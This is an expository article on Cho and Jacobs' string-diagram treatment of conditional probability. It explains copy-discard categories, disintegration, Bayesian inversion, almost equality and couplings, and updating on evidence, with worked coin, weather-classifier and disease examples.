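# Cho and Jacobs on disintegration and Bayesian inversion via string diagrams

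## Probability drawn as boxes and wires

*Disintegration and Bayesian Inversion via String Diagrams* is a paper by the computer scientists Kenta Cho and Bart Jacobs on the foundations of conditional probability. They posted it online in August 2017 and published it in *Mathematical Structures in Computer Science* in 2019. The paper starts from a rule taught in any first course in probability, that a joint probability is a conditional probability times a marginal one: P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x). For instance, the chance of rain and a late train is the chance of rain times the chance of a late train given rain. Cho and Jacobs recast this rule as an equation between processes, which makes explicit two operations that the usual notation hides, copying and discarding. The equation needs copying because x occurs twice on the right-hand side, and discarding because P(x) is what remains of P(x, y)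 when one ignores y. The paper gives these operations a few simple laws and builds conditional probability on them, using diagrams in which boxes stand for random processes and wires for the values that pass between them.

### States and channels

The basic process is a channel. A channel from X to Y assigns to each element of X a probability distribution over Y. Probabilists call it a Markov kernel, and when both sets are finite it amounts to a table of probabilities whose entries, for each input, sum to one. A state is a channel with no input, which leaves just one distribution. Jacobs and Zanasi (2018), in *The Logical Essentials of Bayesian Reasoning*, write states as weighted sums, for example

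ω = ⅓|a⟩ + ½|b⟩ + ⅙|c⟩

for the distribution that gives a, b and c the probabilities ⅓, ½ and ⅙. The brackets come from quantum theory, and all they do here is keep the outcomes apart from their weights.

Channels compose in sequence. Suppose a channel f takes a to ½|0⟩ + ½|1⟩, and with certainty takes b to 1 and c to 0. Running f on the output of ω, written f ∘ ω ("f after ω"), gives 0 with probability ⅓ · ½ + ⅙ = ⅓ and 1 with probability ⅓ · ½ + ½ = ⅔. Channels also compose in parallel. The channel f ⊗ g applies f to the first of two inputs and g to the second, independently, so on input (x, y) the output (u, v) has probability f(x)(u) · g(y)(v). A state on two or more parallel wires is a joint state.

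Category theory studies this kind of composition in general. A category consists of types and processes between them that can be chained. Here, the types are the kinds of value a process can take in or put out. If processes can also run side by side, and wires can cross, the category is called symmetric monoidal. A string diagram depicts a composite process in such a category. In one common convention, boxes stacked up the page are composed in sequence, and boxes next to each other are composed in parallel. A state is a box with no wire coming in. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021) suggests reading a diagram by imagining an element that travels along the wire and changes at random in each box.

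Reasoning with pictures is safe only if redrawing a picture never changes the process it depicts. The guarantee is a coherence theorem, which Cho and Jacobs state before they introduce any probability and which goes back to work by André Joyal and Ross Street. An equation between composite processes follows from the axioms of symmetric monoidal categories if and only if the diagrams of its two sides are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same boxes joined in the same way, however long or bent the wires. Take the law

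(h ⊗ k) ∘ (f ⊗ g) = (h ∘ f) ⊗ (k ∘ g).

An algebraic proof has to cite the interchange law, (h ∘ f) ⊗ (k ∘ g) = (h ⊗ k) ∘ (f ⊗ g), but in string diagrams both sides are the same drawing, with f below h on the left and g below k on the right. Anything one can derive from the axioms by algebra, one can also derive by redrawing.

### Copying and discarding

Every type X in the paper comes with two processes. The copier, copy: X → X ⊗ X, takes a value x to the pair (x, x) with certainty. The discarder, discard: X → I, takes x to nothing, where I is the type drawn as no wire. Discarding one wire of a joint state ω sums the probabilities over that wire's values, which leaves a marginal. The first marginal is ω₁ = (id ⊗ discard) ∘ ω, where id is a bare wire that leaves the first value unchanged.

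Copying and discarding must obey laws that make each type a *commutative comonoid*. Perrone (2022) describes these laws in words in *Markov Categories and Entropy*. Copying a value and then discarding one of the copies is the same as doing nothing. A third copy can be made from either of the first two, with the same result. Swapping the two copies has no effect. For parallel wires, copying or discarding a pair must also be the same as copying or discarding each of its members.

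With a copier in hand, the rule from the first course becomes a diagram. Take the state ω and channel f from above and form

(id ⊗ f) ∘ copy ∘ ω.

The value from ω splits onto two wires; one runs straight out and the other passes through f. The result is the joint state ⅙|a0⟩ + ⅙|a1⟩ + ½|b1⟩ + ⅙|c0⟩. Discarding its second wire gives back ω. Discarding its first leaves ⅓|0⟩ + ⅔|1⟩, which is f ∘ ω again. A marginal and a conditional can always be combined into a joint state this way. The paper's main concern is the reverse, finding f from the joint state, which is the "disintegration" in its title.

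The coherence theorem does not by itself cover copying and discarding. A wire that splits, with one branch ending in a discarder, equals a bare wire by the copying laws, but the two drawings are not isomorphic. Yin (2022), in *A graphical construction of free Markov categories*, makes this point and adds rules of "surgery" on diagrams to handle such cases. Fritz and Liang (2022), in *Free gs-monoidal categories and free Markov categories*, instead treat a diagram as a combinatorial network in which each wire is a single node, so copying a value just means attaching several boxes to one node. In practice, a proof in this style mixes free redrawing with explicit uses of the copying laws.

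### One coin, copied or flipped twice

Let σ = ½|h⟩ + ½|t⟩ be the flip of a fair coin. Flipping once and copying the result gives

copy ∘ σ = ½|hh⟩ + ½|tt⟩.

Flipping twice gives

σ ⊗ σ = ¼|hh⟩ + ¼|ht⟩ + ¼|th⟩ + ¼|tt⟩.

These two states are different, so copying does not commute with every process. Copying after the flip duplicates the value that came up, whereas copying before it leads to two flips, each of which draws its own value. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* stresses that the copier duplicates the value, not the distribution.

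Discarding either wire of either joint state leaves ½|h⟩ + ½|t⟩, so the two states have the same marginals and differ only in how their wires correlate. In probability, marginals usually don't determine the joint state, and Fritz (2019), in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels*, uses this fact to explain why probability needs its own kind of category. In a cartesian category, such as sets with ordinary functions, a joint state is just a pair of marginals.

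Bias the coin so that heads has probability p. One flip with a copy now gives two heads with probability p, and two flips give two heads with probability p². These agree only when p is 0 or 1, which is to say when the coin is not random at all. The same test works for channels. A channel f is deterministic if

copy ∘ f = (f ⊗ f) ∘ copy,

so that copying its output is the same as copying its input and running it on each copy. The reference site nLab's *Markov category* gives the example of a process that adds the roll of a die to a number x. Roll once and copy, and the result is a pair (x + n, x + n). Copy x and roll for each copy, and the result is (x + m, x + n), where m and n usually differ.

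### CD-categories

Cho and Jacobs define a CD-category (for "copy" and "discard") as a symmetric monoidal category in which each type has a copier and a discarder that obey the laws above. The definition does not involve numbers or require processes to commute with copying or discarding.

Ordinary probability satisfies one of these two conditions. The paper calls a process f *causal* if discard ∘ f = discard, that is, if running f and throwing away the output has the same effect as throwing away the input at the start. A CD-category is *affine* if all its processes are causal. For a table of probabilities, the left-hand side at input x is the sum of f(x)(y) over all y, and the right-hand side is 1, so the affine condition requires probabilities to sum to one. A machine that flips a fair coin but loses it one time in ten has output 0.45|h⟩ + 0.45|t⟩, and discarding that output leaves 0.9.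 Such a machine fits in a CD-category but not in an affine one, unless one adds "lost" as a third outcome.

The condition is equivalent to each type having exactly one process to I, the discarder. This rules out other processes with an input and no output, which Cho and Jacobs use to represent evidence. That is one reason to define the wider class first, and another is to allow partial processes. In *Partializations of Markov categories*, Shah Mohammed (2025) gives the example of the long-run average of an infinite sequence, which exists only when the averages converge. The paper constructs a CD-category for random processes that have no output on some of their inputs.

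Requiring every process to commute with copying as well as discarding would rule out randomness. *Weakly Markov categories and weakly affine monads* (2023) recalls that such a category is cartesian, which means all its processes are deterministic.

Fritz and Liang trace the structure to Fabio Gadducci's 1996 thesis, which called it a *gs-monoidal category* and used it for graph-like representations of formal expressions. The letters "gs" stand for garbage (deletion) and sharing (copying). Fritz later named the affine case a Markov category, the term most of the subsequent literature uses.

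### Two models of the same laws

Discrete probability is the simpler of the paper's two main models. Its types are sets, and a channel sends each input to a distribution with finite support, one that gives positive probability to only finitely many outcomes. The standard construction of this category uses the distribution monad D. This takes a set X to the set D(X) of such distributions over X, and it comes with a rule for averaging a distribution over distributions into a single distribution. Composition needs exactly that rule. A channel c from X to Y produces a random y, a channel d from Y to Z turns each y into a distribution over Z, and averaging over y gives

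(d ∘ c)(x)(z) = Σ_y c(x)(y) · d(y)(z).

For a continuous quantity every single value may have probability zero, and a sum over values is then useless. The second model therefore replaces sets by measurable spaces, which are sets with a chosen collection of subsets that can bear probabilities, and distributions by probability measures on those subsets. A channel c now gives each x a probability measure c(x) on Y, and the probability of any fixed subset has to vary measurably with x. The Giry monad, which takes a space to the space of probability measures on it, does the job that D does for sets. The sum turns into an integral: for a measurable subset C of Z,

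(d ∘ c)(x)(C) = ∫_Y d(y)(C) c(x)(dy).

Copying carries over easily. The copier at x assigns probability 1 to a rectangle A × B if x lies in both A and B, and 0 otherwise.

A coin of unknown bias uses both kinds of type and shows how much the copier's position matters. Let u be the uniform measure on [0, 1], and let flip be the channel that takes a bias p to p|h⟩ + (1 − p)|t⟩. Heads then has probability ∫ p dp = ½. We can combine these parts in three ways to get a pair of outcomes.

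| Wiring | hh | ht | th | tt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the outcome: copy ∘ flip ∘ u | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Copy the bias: (flip ⊗ flip) ∘ copy ∘ u | ⅓ | ⅙ | ⅙ | ⅓ |
| Copy nothing: (flip ∘ u) ⊗ (flip ∘ u) | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |

The middle row describes one coin of unknown bias flipped twice, and its first entry is ∫ p² dp = ⅓. The flips are independent given the bias, but a head on the first flip makes a high bias more likely, which raises the chance of a second head from ½ to ⅓ ÷ ½ = ⅔. The bottom row describes two coins with separately drawn biases, so the first flip gives no information about the second.

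The laws of an affine CD-category also hold outside probability. Fritz describes a model in which a process specifies only which outputs are possible for each input, with at least one always possible. In this model, flipping a coin and copying the result can give hh or tt, while flipping twice can give any of the four pairs. A proof that uses only these laws also holds there, where it concerns possible outputs instead of probabilities.

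### Precursors

The category of measurable spaces and channels is much older than the paper. According to nLab, William Lawvere described it in unpublished notes in 1962, Nikolai Chentsov studied it independently in 1965, and Michèle Giry derived it in 1982 from the monad now named after her. All three described one particular category. General laws for copying and discarding came later and piecemeal, and Peter Golubtsov's axioms of 1999 were among the early ones.

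Bayesian networks, which represent the dependencies among random variables as a directed graph, provided one route to those laws. Fong's 2013 Oxford master's thesis, *Causal Theories*, turns such a graph into a small symmetric monoidal category. A model of that category assigns a measurable space to each variable and a channel to each mechanism, so the variables no longer have to be discrete. The construction already relies on copying and discarding, but Fritz and Liang point out that Fong never defines the general kind of category involved. Fong built on the work of Bob Coecke and Robert Spekkens, who had represented Bayesian inference with string diagrams in 2011, using somewhat different axioms.

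Cho and Jacobs place two other projects close to their own. Jared Culbertson and Kirk Sturtz gave a categorical account of Bayesian probability, but it was less axiomatic and used a specific category of measurable spaces. Clerc, Danos, Dahlqvist and Garnier took Bayesian inversion, which reverses a channel so that it runs from outputs to inputs, as their primitive notion. Cho and Jacobs instead start by splitting a joint state and obtain the reversed channel from that.

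## Extracting and reversing conditional probabilities

### Splitting a joint state

Disintegration starts from a joint state ω on X ⊗ Y and looks for a state σ on X and a channel c from X to Y that rebuild it as (id ⊗ c) ∘ copy ∘ σ. Discarding the Y wire of the rebuilt state leaves σ, because c is causal. Hence σ has to be the marginal ω₁, and only the channel remains to be found. Cho and Jacobs accordingly define a disintegration of ω as a channel c: X → Y with

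ω = (id ⊗ c) ∘ copy ∘ ω₁.

On the right-hand side, one copy of a value x from the marginal is output unchanged, and the other passes through c to produce y. The mirror-image equation, ω = (c′ ⊗ id) ∘ copy ∘ ω₂, defines a disintegration c′ from Y to X.

In discrete probability the equation reads ω(x, y) = c(x)(y) · ω₁(x). Wherever ω₁(x) is not zero, one can divide:

c(x)(y) = ω(x, y) / ω₁(x),

which is the textbook definition of P(y | x). Take the joint state ⅙|a0⟩ + ⅙|a1⟩ + ½|b1⟩ + ⅙|c0⟩ from the previous section. Its first marginal gives a probability ⅓, so at a the disintegration is ½|0⟩ + ½|1⟩, and at b and c it is 1 and 0 with certainty. This is the channel f that went into the joint state. Now add a fourth element e to X, with probability zero. At e the equation says only that 0 = 0, so any distribution will do there. Discrete disintegrations therefore always exist but need not be unique.

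For measurable spaces the equation becomes

ω(A × B) = ∫_A c(x)(B) ω₁(dx)

for all measurable A ⊆ X and B ⊆ Y. Probabilists know such a c as a *regular conditional probability*, and finding one is much harder.

### Where disintegrations exist

One cannot divide by ω₁(x) when every single x has probability zero, but one can try to build c one set at a time. For a fixed set B, the measure that takes A to ω(A × B) is zero wherever ω₁ is, so by the Radon–Nikodym theorem there is a density p_B with ω(A × B) = ∫_A p_B(x) ω₁(dx), and p_B(x) is a candidate for c(x)(B). But c(x) also has to be a probability measure for each x. For disjoint sets B₁, B₂, …, the density of the union equals the sum of the densities only for x outside some null set (a set of probability zero). As Makkar explains in *A Note On Conditional Probability*, this null set may change with the sequence of sets. There are uncountably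 many sequences, and a union of uncountably many null sets need not be null.

In a standard kind of counterexample, the candidates cannot be combined into a disintegration. Let X be the interval [0, 1] with the uniform measure. The axiom of choice yields a subset M such that neither M nor its complement contains a Borel set of positive length. Let Y be the same interval with M added to its measurable sets, and extend the uniform measure so that M takes up half of every Borel set. Let y be a random point of Y, and let x = y. Because M takes up half of every Borel set, a disintegration c must give M probability ½ at almost every x. But because y equals x, c(x) must also put all its weight on the point x for almost every x. Then c(x)(M) is 1 if x lies in M and 0 otherwise, which contradicts the value ½, so no disintegration exists.

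This cannot happen if Y is standard Borel, meaning isomorphic to a Borel subset of the real line. Cho and Jacobs quote a theorem that every joint state on X × Y then has a disintegration from X to Y, for any measurable space X. Makkar gives a textbook proof for real-valued y, which works because it needs only countably many sets. For each rational r, let F_x(r) be the candidate for the probability that y < r given x. A distribution function has to increase with r, be continuous from the left, and tend to 0 and 1 at the two ends. On the rationals these are countably many conditions, and each fails at most on a null set, so they all hold outside a single null set. Outside that set, F_x extends to all real numbers by limits from below and determines a probability measure c(x). On the null set, c(x) can be the unconditional distribution of y. The half-lines below rational numbers generate all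 Borel sets, so c satisfies the integral equation for every B.

Products of standard Borel spaces are again standard Borel, so these spaces and the channels between them form an affine CD-category. Every joint state in this category disintegrates in both directions, and Cho and Jacobs say that such a category *admits disintegration*. Their general theorems can take this property as a hypothesis, so measure theory is needed only to prove that standard Borel spaces have it. In *Disintegration Theorem*, Hirata (2023) formalised a slightly more general version of that proof, for σ-finite measures, in a form that a computer can check.

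Standard Borel spaces are a convenient class for which regular conditional probabilities exist, but not the largest. Faden's *The Existence of Regular Conditional Probabilities* (1985) gives necessary and sufficient conditions; for countably generated spaces, the condition is a property called perfection. Fritz points out that conditionals rarely exist if channels must vary continuously, rather than just measurably, with their input.

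### Running a channel backwards

Often one has a channel from causes to effects and wants to reason from effects to causes. For example, if all the taxis in a city are yellow, it does not logically follow that a yellow car is a taxi. nLab's *Bayesian inversion* observes that probability theory nevertheless has a way to reverse the statement. This requires a prior state as well as the channel.

Let σ be a state on X and c a channel from X to Y. Combine them into a joint state, then disintegrate that joint state in the other direction, from Y to X. The resulting channel d is a Bayesian inversion of c for σ, and it satisfies

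(id ⊗ c) ∘ copy ∘ σ = (d ⊗ id) ∘ copy ∘ c ∘ σ.

On the left, x comes from the prior, one copy goes out, and the other produces y. On the right, y comes first, from the output distribution c ∘ σ. One copy of it goes out and the other passes backwards through d to produce x. Both sides are joint states on X ⊗ Y. In the discrete case the equation says c(x)(y) · σ(x) = d(y)(x) · (c ∘ σ)(y), and dividing gives

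d(y)(x) = c(x)(y) · σ(x) / Σ_x′ c(x′)(y) · σ(x′),

which is Bayes' formula.

For the channel f and the state ω = ⅓|a⟩ + ½|b⟩ + ⅙|c⟩ from before, the inversion d takes 0 to ½|a⟩ + ½|c⟩ and 1 to ¼|a⟩ + ¾|b⟩. It restores the prior, meaning d ∘ f ∘ ω = ω, but it does not undo f, since starting from a and applying f and then d gives ⅜|a⟩ + ⅜|b⟩ + ¼|c⟩. For this reason, nLab calls the common name "Bayesian inverse" somewhat improper.

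For measurable spaces the condition is

∫_A c(x)(B) σ(dx) = ∫_B d(y)(A) (c ∘ σ)(dy).

Inversions, like disintegrations, can fail to exist here. According to nLab, an inversion exists when X is standard Borel and either Y is also standard Borel or c is deterministic. The theorem that Cho and Jacobs quote makes the condition on Y or c unnecessary, because d is a disintegration with outputs in X, and only the output space has to be standard Borel. When σ and c have densities, Bayes' formula for densities gives d directly.

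Inversion is by construction a special case of disintegration, but Cho and Jacobs prove that one can also get every disintegration from an inversion. Start with a joint state ω on X ⊗ Y and treat the projection π₁ = id ⊗ discard, which keeps x and throws y away, as a channel with prior ω. An inversion of π₁ is a channel d from X to X ⊗ Y that takes x to a random pair, and it satisfies

(id ⊗ π₁) ∘ copy ∘ ω = (d ⊗ id) ∘ copy ∘ ω₁.

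The left-hand side outputs the pair (x, y) and a second copy of x. Discarding the first x on both sides leaves ω with its wires swapped on the left, and a marginal value x together with the output of (discard ⊗ id) ∘ d on the right, so (discard ⊗ id) ∘ d is a disintegration of ω. A category therefore admits disintegration exactly when every channel in it has a Bayesian inversion for every prior. The proof uses only the copying and discarding laws, so it applies to both finite tables and measures.

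### A classifier with fourteen rows

Cho and Jacobs apply both operations to a small example from a data-mining textbook by Witten and colleagues. For each of 14 days, a table records the outlook (sunny, overcast or rainy), the temperature (hot, mild or cool), the humidity (high or normal), whether it was windy, and whether people played outside. They played on nine days. The task is to find the probability that people play on a day that is sunny, cool, humid and windy.

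The table becomes a joint state τ on five wires, with weight 1/14 on each row. Its last marginal is the prior π = 9/14|yes⟩ + 5/14|no⟩. For each weather feature, one discards the other three and disintegrates what is left, which gives a channel from play to that feature. The outlook channel, for instance, takes "yes" to 2/9|sunny⟩ + 4/9|overcast⟩ + 3/9|rainy⟩, because two of the nine days with play were sunny, four were overcast and three were rainy. The four channels assign these probabilities to the day in question:

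| Feature | Given play | Given no play |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 2/9 | 3/5 |
| Cool | 3/9 | 1/5 |
| High humidity | 3/9 | 4/5 |
| Windy | 3/9 | 3/5 |

The classifier is "naive" because it assumes that the four features are independent given whether people played. Cho and Jacobs express this assumption by copying the value of play onto four wires and applying one channel to each, which gives a single channel from play to all four features. The Bayesian inversion of this channel for π answers the question. The weight for play is (2/9) · (3/9)³ · (9/14) ≈ 0.0053, and the weight for no play is (3/5) · (1/5) · (4/5) · (3/5) · (5/14) ≈ 0.0206. Dividing the first weight by the sum of the two gives a probability of play of 0.205, the same figure that Witten and colleagues computed without channels.

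The shortcut of disintegrating τ directly, from the four weather wires to play, does not determine an answer for a sunny, cool, humid and windy day. The table has no such day, since all four of its cool days had normal humidity. The marginal of τ on the weather wires gives this input probability zero, so a disintegration may return any distribution there. There are 3 · 3 · 2 · 2 = 36 possible combinations of weather, and the 14 rows all have different ones. A direct disintegration therefore repeats the recorded answer with certainty on those 14 inputs and is arbitrary on the other 22.

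The naive assumption fills in the missing answers by replacing τ with a different joint state, in which all 36 combinations have positive probability. The figure 0.205 is thus only as good as that assumption, which 14 rows can hardly test. Under independence, one would expect 9 · (3/9) · (3/9) = 1 cool and humid day with play and 5 · (1/5) · (4/5) = 0.8 without. The table has no cool and humid days, but this discrepancy is small for a table of 14 rows.

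### Almost equality

Two direct disintegrations of τ may disagree completely about the sunny, cool, humid and windy day, and yet both rebuild τ exactly. To handle such cases, Cho and Jacobs define a weaker form of equality. Channels c and d from X to Y are *almost equal* with respect to a state σ on X, or σ-almost equal, if

(id ⊗ c) ∘ copy ∘ σ = (id ⊗ d) ∘ copy ∘ σ.

One copy of the value from σ is output directly, and the other goes through the channel c or d. If the resulting joint states are equal, c and d are σ-almost equal. Any two disintegrations of ω are therefore ω₁-almost equal, because both joint states are ω.

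The visible copy of the input matters because different channels can produce the same output. Let σ be a fair coin, and compare the channel that leaves the coin alone with the one that turns it over. Both output a fair coin. But when the input is kept alongside the output, the first gives ½|hh⟩ + ½|tt⟩ and the second gives ½|ht⟩ + ½|th⟩, so the channels are not almost equal.

In discrete probability, almost equality means that c(x) = d(x) for every x with σ(x) ≠ 0. For measurable spaces, it means that for each measurable set B, the probabilities c(x)(B) and d(x)(B) agree outside a null set of x, which can depend on B. If countably many sets generate the measurable sets of Y, as they do for a standard Borel space, one null set works for all B because a countable union of null sets is null. Then c(x) = d(x) for almost every x. Chang and Pollard (1997) recall a similar indeterminacy in Kolmogorov's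 older, abstract approach, which fixes a conditional expectation only up to almost-sure equivalence.

Almost equality always refers to a particular state. Two disintegrations of the weather table that are interchangeable for τ stop being interchangeable if a new distribution gives weight to cool, humid days. For continuous data, almost equality can leave the result of conditioning on a single observation undetermined. Dahlqvist, Garnier and colleagues (2018), in *Borel Kernels and their Approximation, Categorically*, treat almost equal channels as the same, so that each channel has exactly one Bayesian inversion. Their example is a program that draws x from a standard normal distribution and observes the value 0.5 from a normal distribution centred on x. They find the probability that x exceeds 1 by evaluating the inverted channel at 0.5. But that point has probability zero, so an inversion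 defined only up to almost equality has no definite value there. Bayes' formula for densities selects a version that varies continuously with the observation and gives a probability of about 0.14, but the equation that defines an inversion does not determine this choice.

Fritz proves that better axioms could not make conditionals unique in a setting where the joint state may also depend on an input. If the joint state consists of two copies of an input y, a conditional is a channel that predicts the second copy from y and the first copy. It can return either of its two inputs, since they always agree. If conditionals were unique, returning the first input and returning the second would be the same channel, even on inputs that differ. Feeding in the outputs of any two channels f and g between the same types would then give f = g. Uniqueness is therefore possible only in a category with at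 most one channel between any two types.

### Channels and couplings

A *coupling* of a state σ on X and a state τ on Y is a joint state whose marginals are σ and τ. Cho and Jacobs prove that, in any affine CD-category that admits disintegration, these couplings correspond one-to-one with channels c satisfying c ∘ σ = τ, if σ-almost equal channels are treated as the same.

The correspondence takes c to (id ⊗ c) ∘ copy ∘ σ. By the definition of almost equality, two channels produce the same coupling exactly when they are σ-almost equal. Every coupling arises in this way because it has a disintegration. For two fair coins, the channels that preserve fairness keep the face with some probability p and turn it over otherwise. The corresponding coupling is

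(p/2)|hh⟩ + ((1 − p)/2)|ht⟩ + ((1 − p)/2)|th⟩ + (p/2)|tt⟩.

At p = 1 this is one flip with its result copied, at p = ½ it is two independent flips, and at p = 0 the coins always differ.

Swapping the wires of a coupling of σ and τ gives a coupling of τ and σ. Bayesian inversion is therefore a one-to-one correspondence between channels from X to Y that take σ to τ, up to σ-almost equality, and channels from Y to X that take τ to σ, up to τ-almost equality. Clerc and colleagues had proved this for standard Borel spaces, and Cho and Jacobs recover their theorem as one instance.

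### Starting from a map instead

The word "disintegration" also has another meaning. Parzygnat (2020), in *Inverses, disintegrations, and Bayesian inversion in quantum Markov categories*, starts from a channel f: X → Y and a state p on X, with no joint state, and writes q = f ∘ p for the output distribution. A disintegration of f is then a channel g from Y to X with

g ∘ q = p and f ∘ g = id, up to q-almost equality.

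So g must restore the original distribution, and applying f after g must return the starting value. If f maps the roll of a fair die to its parity, then g maps "even" to ⅓|2⟩ + ⅓|4⟩ + ⅓|6⟩, and f maps each of these rolls back to "even".

This asks for more than Bayesian inversion does. The earlier channel f, which sends a to 0 or 1 at random, b to 1 and c to 0, has a Bayesian inversion but no disintegration in this sense. For f to recover 0 and 1 with certainty, g would have to send 0 to c and 1 to b. Then g would never output a, although a has probability ⅓. Parzygnat proves that in ordinary probability f has a disintegration exactly when it has a Bayesian inversion and is deterministic up to p-almost equality. His kind of disintegration can still be used to disintegrate a joint state in the sense of Cho and Jacobs. Disintegrating the projection onto X in Parzygnat's sense gives a channel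 from X to X ⊗ Y, and keeping only the Y output gives the disintegration of the joint state.

Parzygnat's example of an error-correcting code shows that the random channel may even come first in time. In Hamming's code, the sender encodes a four-bit message as seven bits, at most one of which flips in transit, and the receiver recovers the message by a fixed procedure. Applying this procedure after the error channel returns the message exactly, so the error channel is a disintegration of the recovery procedure.

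The reason for starting from a map comes from quantum theory, where density matrices take the place of probability distributions and physical processes are *completely positive* maps, which turn states into states even when they act on only part of a larger system. No physical process copies an arbitrary quantum state. Parzygnat therefore places the physical processes inside a larger category that does have a copying map, and uses this map to write equations without requiring it to be physical. Much of the classical account still holds. Almost equality, defined by the same diagram, agrees with a notion that Parzygnat and Benjamin Russo had found independently for operator algebras. Physical Bayesian inversions are still unique up to almost equality. Every invertible physical process that preserves the given states still has a disintegration, and every process with a disintegration has a Bayesian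 inversion.

Existence is where the quantum case differs, even for finite systems. Let F be a quantum channel, written as a map from observables of the output to observables of the input. Let ρ be the prior density matrix and σ the one that results at the output, and suppose that σ is invertible. Parzygnat states that a physical Bayesian inversion exists if and only if

F(σB)ρ = ρF(Bσ) for every matrix B.

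This requirement holds automatically if all the matrices commute, as they do in classical probability. *A non-commutative Bayes' theorem* (2020) expresses it as a condition on the Choi matrix, which encodes the whole channel as a single matrix. In a basis where ρ is diagonal, the Choi matrix has to commute with ρ ⊗ σ⁻¹.

The correspondence between channels and couplings fails in both directions. Combining a prior with the identity channel through the unphysical copying map does not, in general, give a physical joint state. Conversely, some physical joint states have no disintegration in the sense of Cho and Jacobs. Parzygnat's example is the Einstein–Podolsky–Rosen state of two particles whose spins are always opposite. The only map that satisfies the defining equation is positive but not completely positive, so it is not a physical process. Still, if a measurement finds one particle's spin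 up along some direction, the map correctly assigns spin down to the other.

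## Updating on evidence and using likelihoods

Learning a fact rules out some outcomes of a joint state, and the probabilities of the remaining outcomes then no longer sum to one. Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński (2025), in *Partial Markov Categories*, illustrate this with the puzzle of the three prisoners. A governor pardons one of the prisoners A, B and C at random and tells only the warden. Prisoner A asks the warden to name someone who will be executed. The warden never names A, and chooses between B and C with a fair coin if A has the pardon. With the warden's answer first and the pardoned prisoner second, the joint state is

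⅙|BA⟩ + ⅙|CA⟩ + ⅓|CB⟩ + ⅓|BC⟩.

The warden's answer, "B", deletes the two terms that begin with C and leaves ⅙|BA⟩ + ⅓|BC⟩, which has a total weight of ½. Dividing by ½ gives A a ⅓ chance of a pardon, the same as before, and C a ⅔ chance.

The intermediate result has total weight ½, so it cannot occur in an affine CD-category, where all processes preserve total probability. Cho and Jacobs therefore drop the affine condition in the last part of their paper.

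### Effects and updated states

In the discrete version of the larger category, a process assigns each input finitely many outcomes with nonnegative weights, which can have any sum. For measurable spaces, Cho and Jacobs use *s-finite kernels*. An s-finite kernel assigns each input a measure and is a sum of countably many kernels, each of which has a total weight that stays below some bound for all inputs. This restriction ensures that the order of integration doesn't matter, which parallel composition requires. The channels form an affine CD-category inside the larger one, so the earlier results still apply to them. The larger category doesn't provide disintegrations that were missing before, because any process that disintegrates a probability measure has total weight one at almost every input, and changing it at the other inputs turns it into a channel.

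An effect on X is a process p: X → I. In the discrete case it assigns a nonnegative number to each x. The effect for an event is 1 on the outcomes in the event and 0 elsewhere, while values in between represent evidence that fits some outcomes better than others. Running p on a state σ gives a single number, the *validity* of p in σ:

σ ⊨ p = p ∘ σ = Σ_x σ(x) · p(x).

This is the expected value of p, and for an event it is the event's probability.

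To update σ on p, one copies the value from σ, outputs one copy and feeds the other to p. The result, (id ⊗ p) ∘ copy ∘ σ, has weight σ(x)p(x) at x and total weight σ ⊨ p. *Normalisation* divides it by that total, if the total has an inverse, and yields the updated state

σ|ₚ(x) = σ(x)p(x) / (σ ⊨ p).

For measurable spaces, the formula is σ|ₚ(A) = ∫_A p(x) σ(dx) / (σ ⊨ p), provided the validity σ ⊨ p is neither zero nor infinite. If p is the effect for an event B, this is σ(A ∩ B)/σ(B), the usual conditional probability of A given B.

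A reviewer of the paper pointed out that σ|ₚ is also a Bayesian inversion of p. Inverting a process from X to I gives a process from I to X, and in the discrete case the defining equation is σ(x)p(x) = σ|ₚ(x) · (σ ⊨ p). But p does not preserve total probability, and Cho and Jacobs left the disintegration of such non-causal processes to future work.

### Three routes to a posterior

Often the evidence concerns one variable and the question another. Let ω be a joint state on X ⊗ Y with disintegrations c₁: X → Y and c₂: Y → X, and let p be an effect on Y. Two further effects come from p. The effect r = p ∘ c₁ on X gives the expected value of p at each x, and t = discard ⊗ p on X ⊗ Y ignores x and applies p to y. Cho and Jacobs prove that, whenever these updates exist,

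ω₁|ᵣ = (ω|ₜ)₁ = c₂ ∘ (ω₂|ₚ).

In the middle, one updates the whole joint state and then discards Y. On the left, one pulls the evidence back to X and updates the marginal on X. Cho and Jacobs call this backward inference. On the right, one updates the marginal on Y and sends the result forward through c₂.

The proof rewrites one diagram in two ways. Before normalisation, the middle state is (id ⊗ p) ∘ ω, since y goes only to p. Replacing ω by (id ⊗ c₁) ∘ copy ∘ ω₁ gives (id ⊗ r) ∘ copy ∘ ω₁, the unnormalised update on the left. Replacing ω by (c₂ ⊗ id) ∘ copy ∘ ω₂ instead gives c₂ applied to (id ⊗ p) ∘ copy ∘ ω₂, the unnormalised update of ω₂. Since c₂ preserves total weight, normalisation divides all three states by the same number, ω₂ ⊨ p.

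The paper's example concerns mood and a disease. A test for the disease is positive with probability 0.9 in people who have it and 0.05 in people who don't. To work out directly what a positive result implies about someone's mood, we multiply each joint probability of mood and disease by the probability of a positive test given that disease status.

| Mood and disease | Joint weight | Chance of positive test | Product |
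|---|---|---|---|
| Good, disease | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Good, no disease | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Bad, disease | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Bad, no disease | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

The products add up to 0.5175, of which good mood accounts for 0.065. The probability of a good mood therefore falls from 0.45 to 0.065/0.5175 ≈ 0.126.

Backward inference uses the disintegration of the joint state from mood to disease. Someone in a good mood has the disease with probability 1/9, and someone in a bad mood with probability 10/11. A positive test then has probability (1/9)(9/10) + (8/9)(1/20) = 13/90 given a good mood and 181/220 given a bad one. The paper prints these two values next to the symbols for disease and no disease, but they are the values for good and bad mood. Weighting the prior on mood by them gives 0.45 · 13/90 = 0.065 and 0.55 · 181/220 = 0.4525. After normalising, the probability of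 a good mood is again 0.126.

Forward inference starts with the disease. The positive test raises its probability from the prior 0.55 to 0.495/0.5175 = 22/23. Under the channel from disease to mood, the probability of a good mood is 1/11 with the disease and 8/9 without it. The probability of a good mood given the positive test is therefore (22/23)(1/11) + (1/23)(8/9) = 26/207 ≈ 0.126.

The choice of route hardly matters with two binary variables. But the joint table grows exponentially with the number of variables, whereas a chain of small channels can carry evidence from one variable to another without requiring that table.

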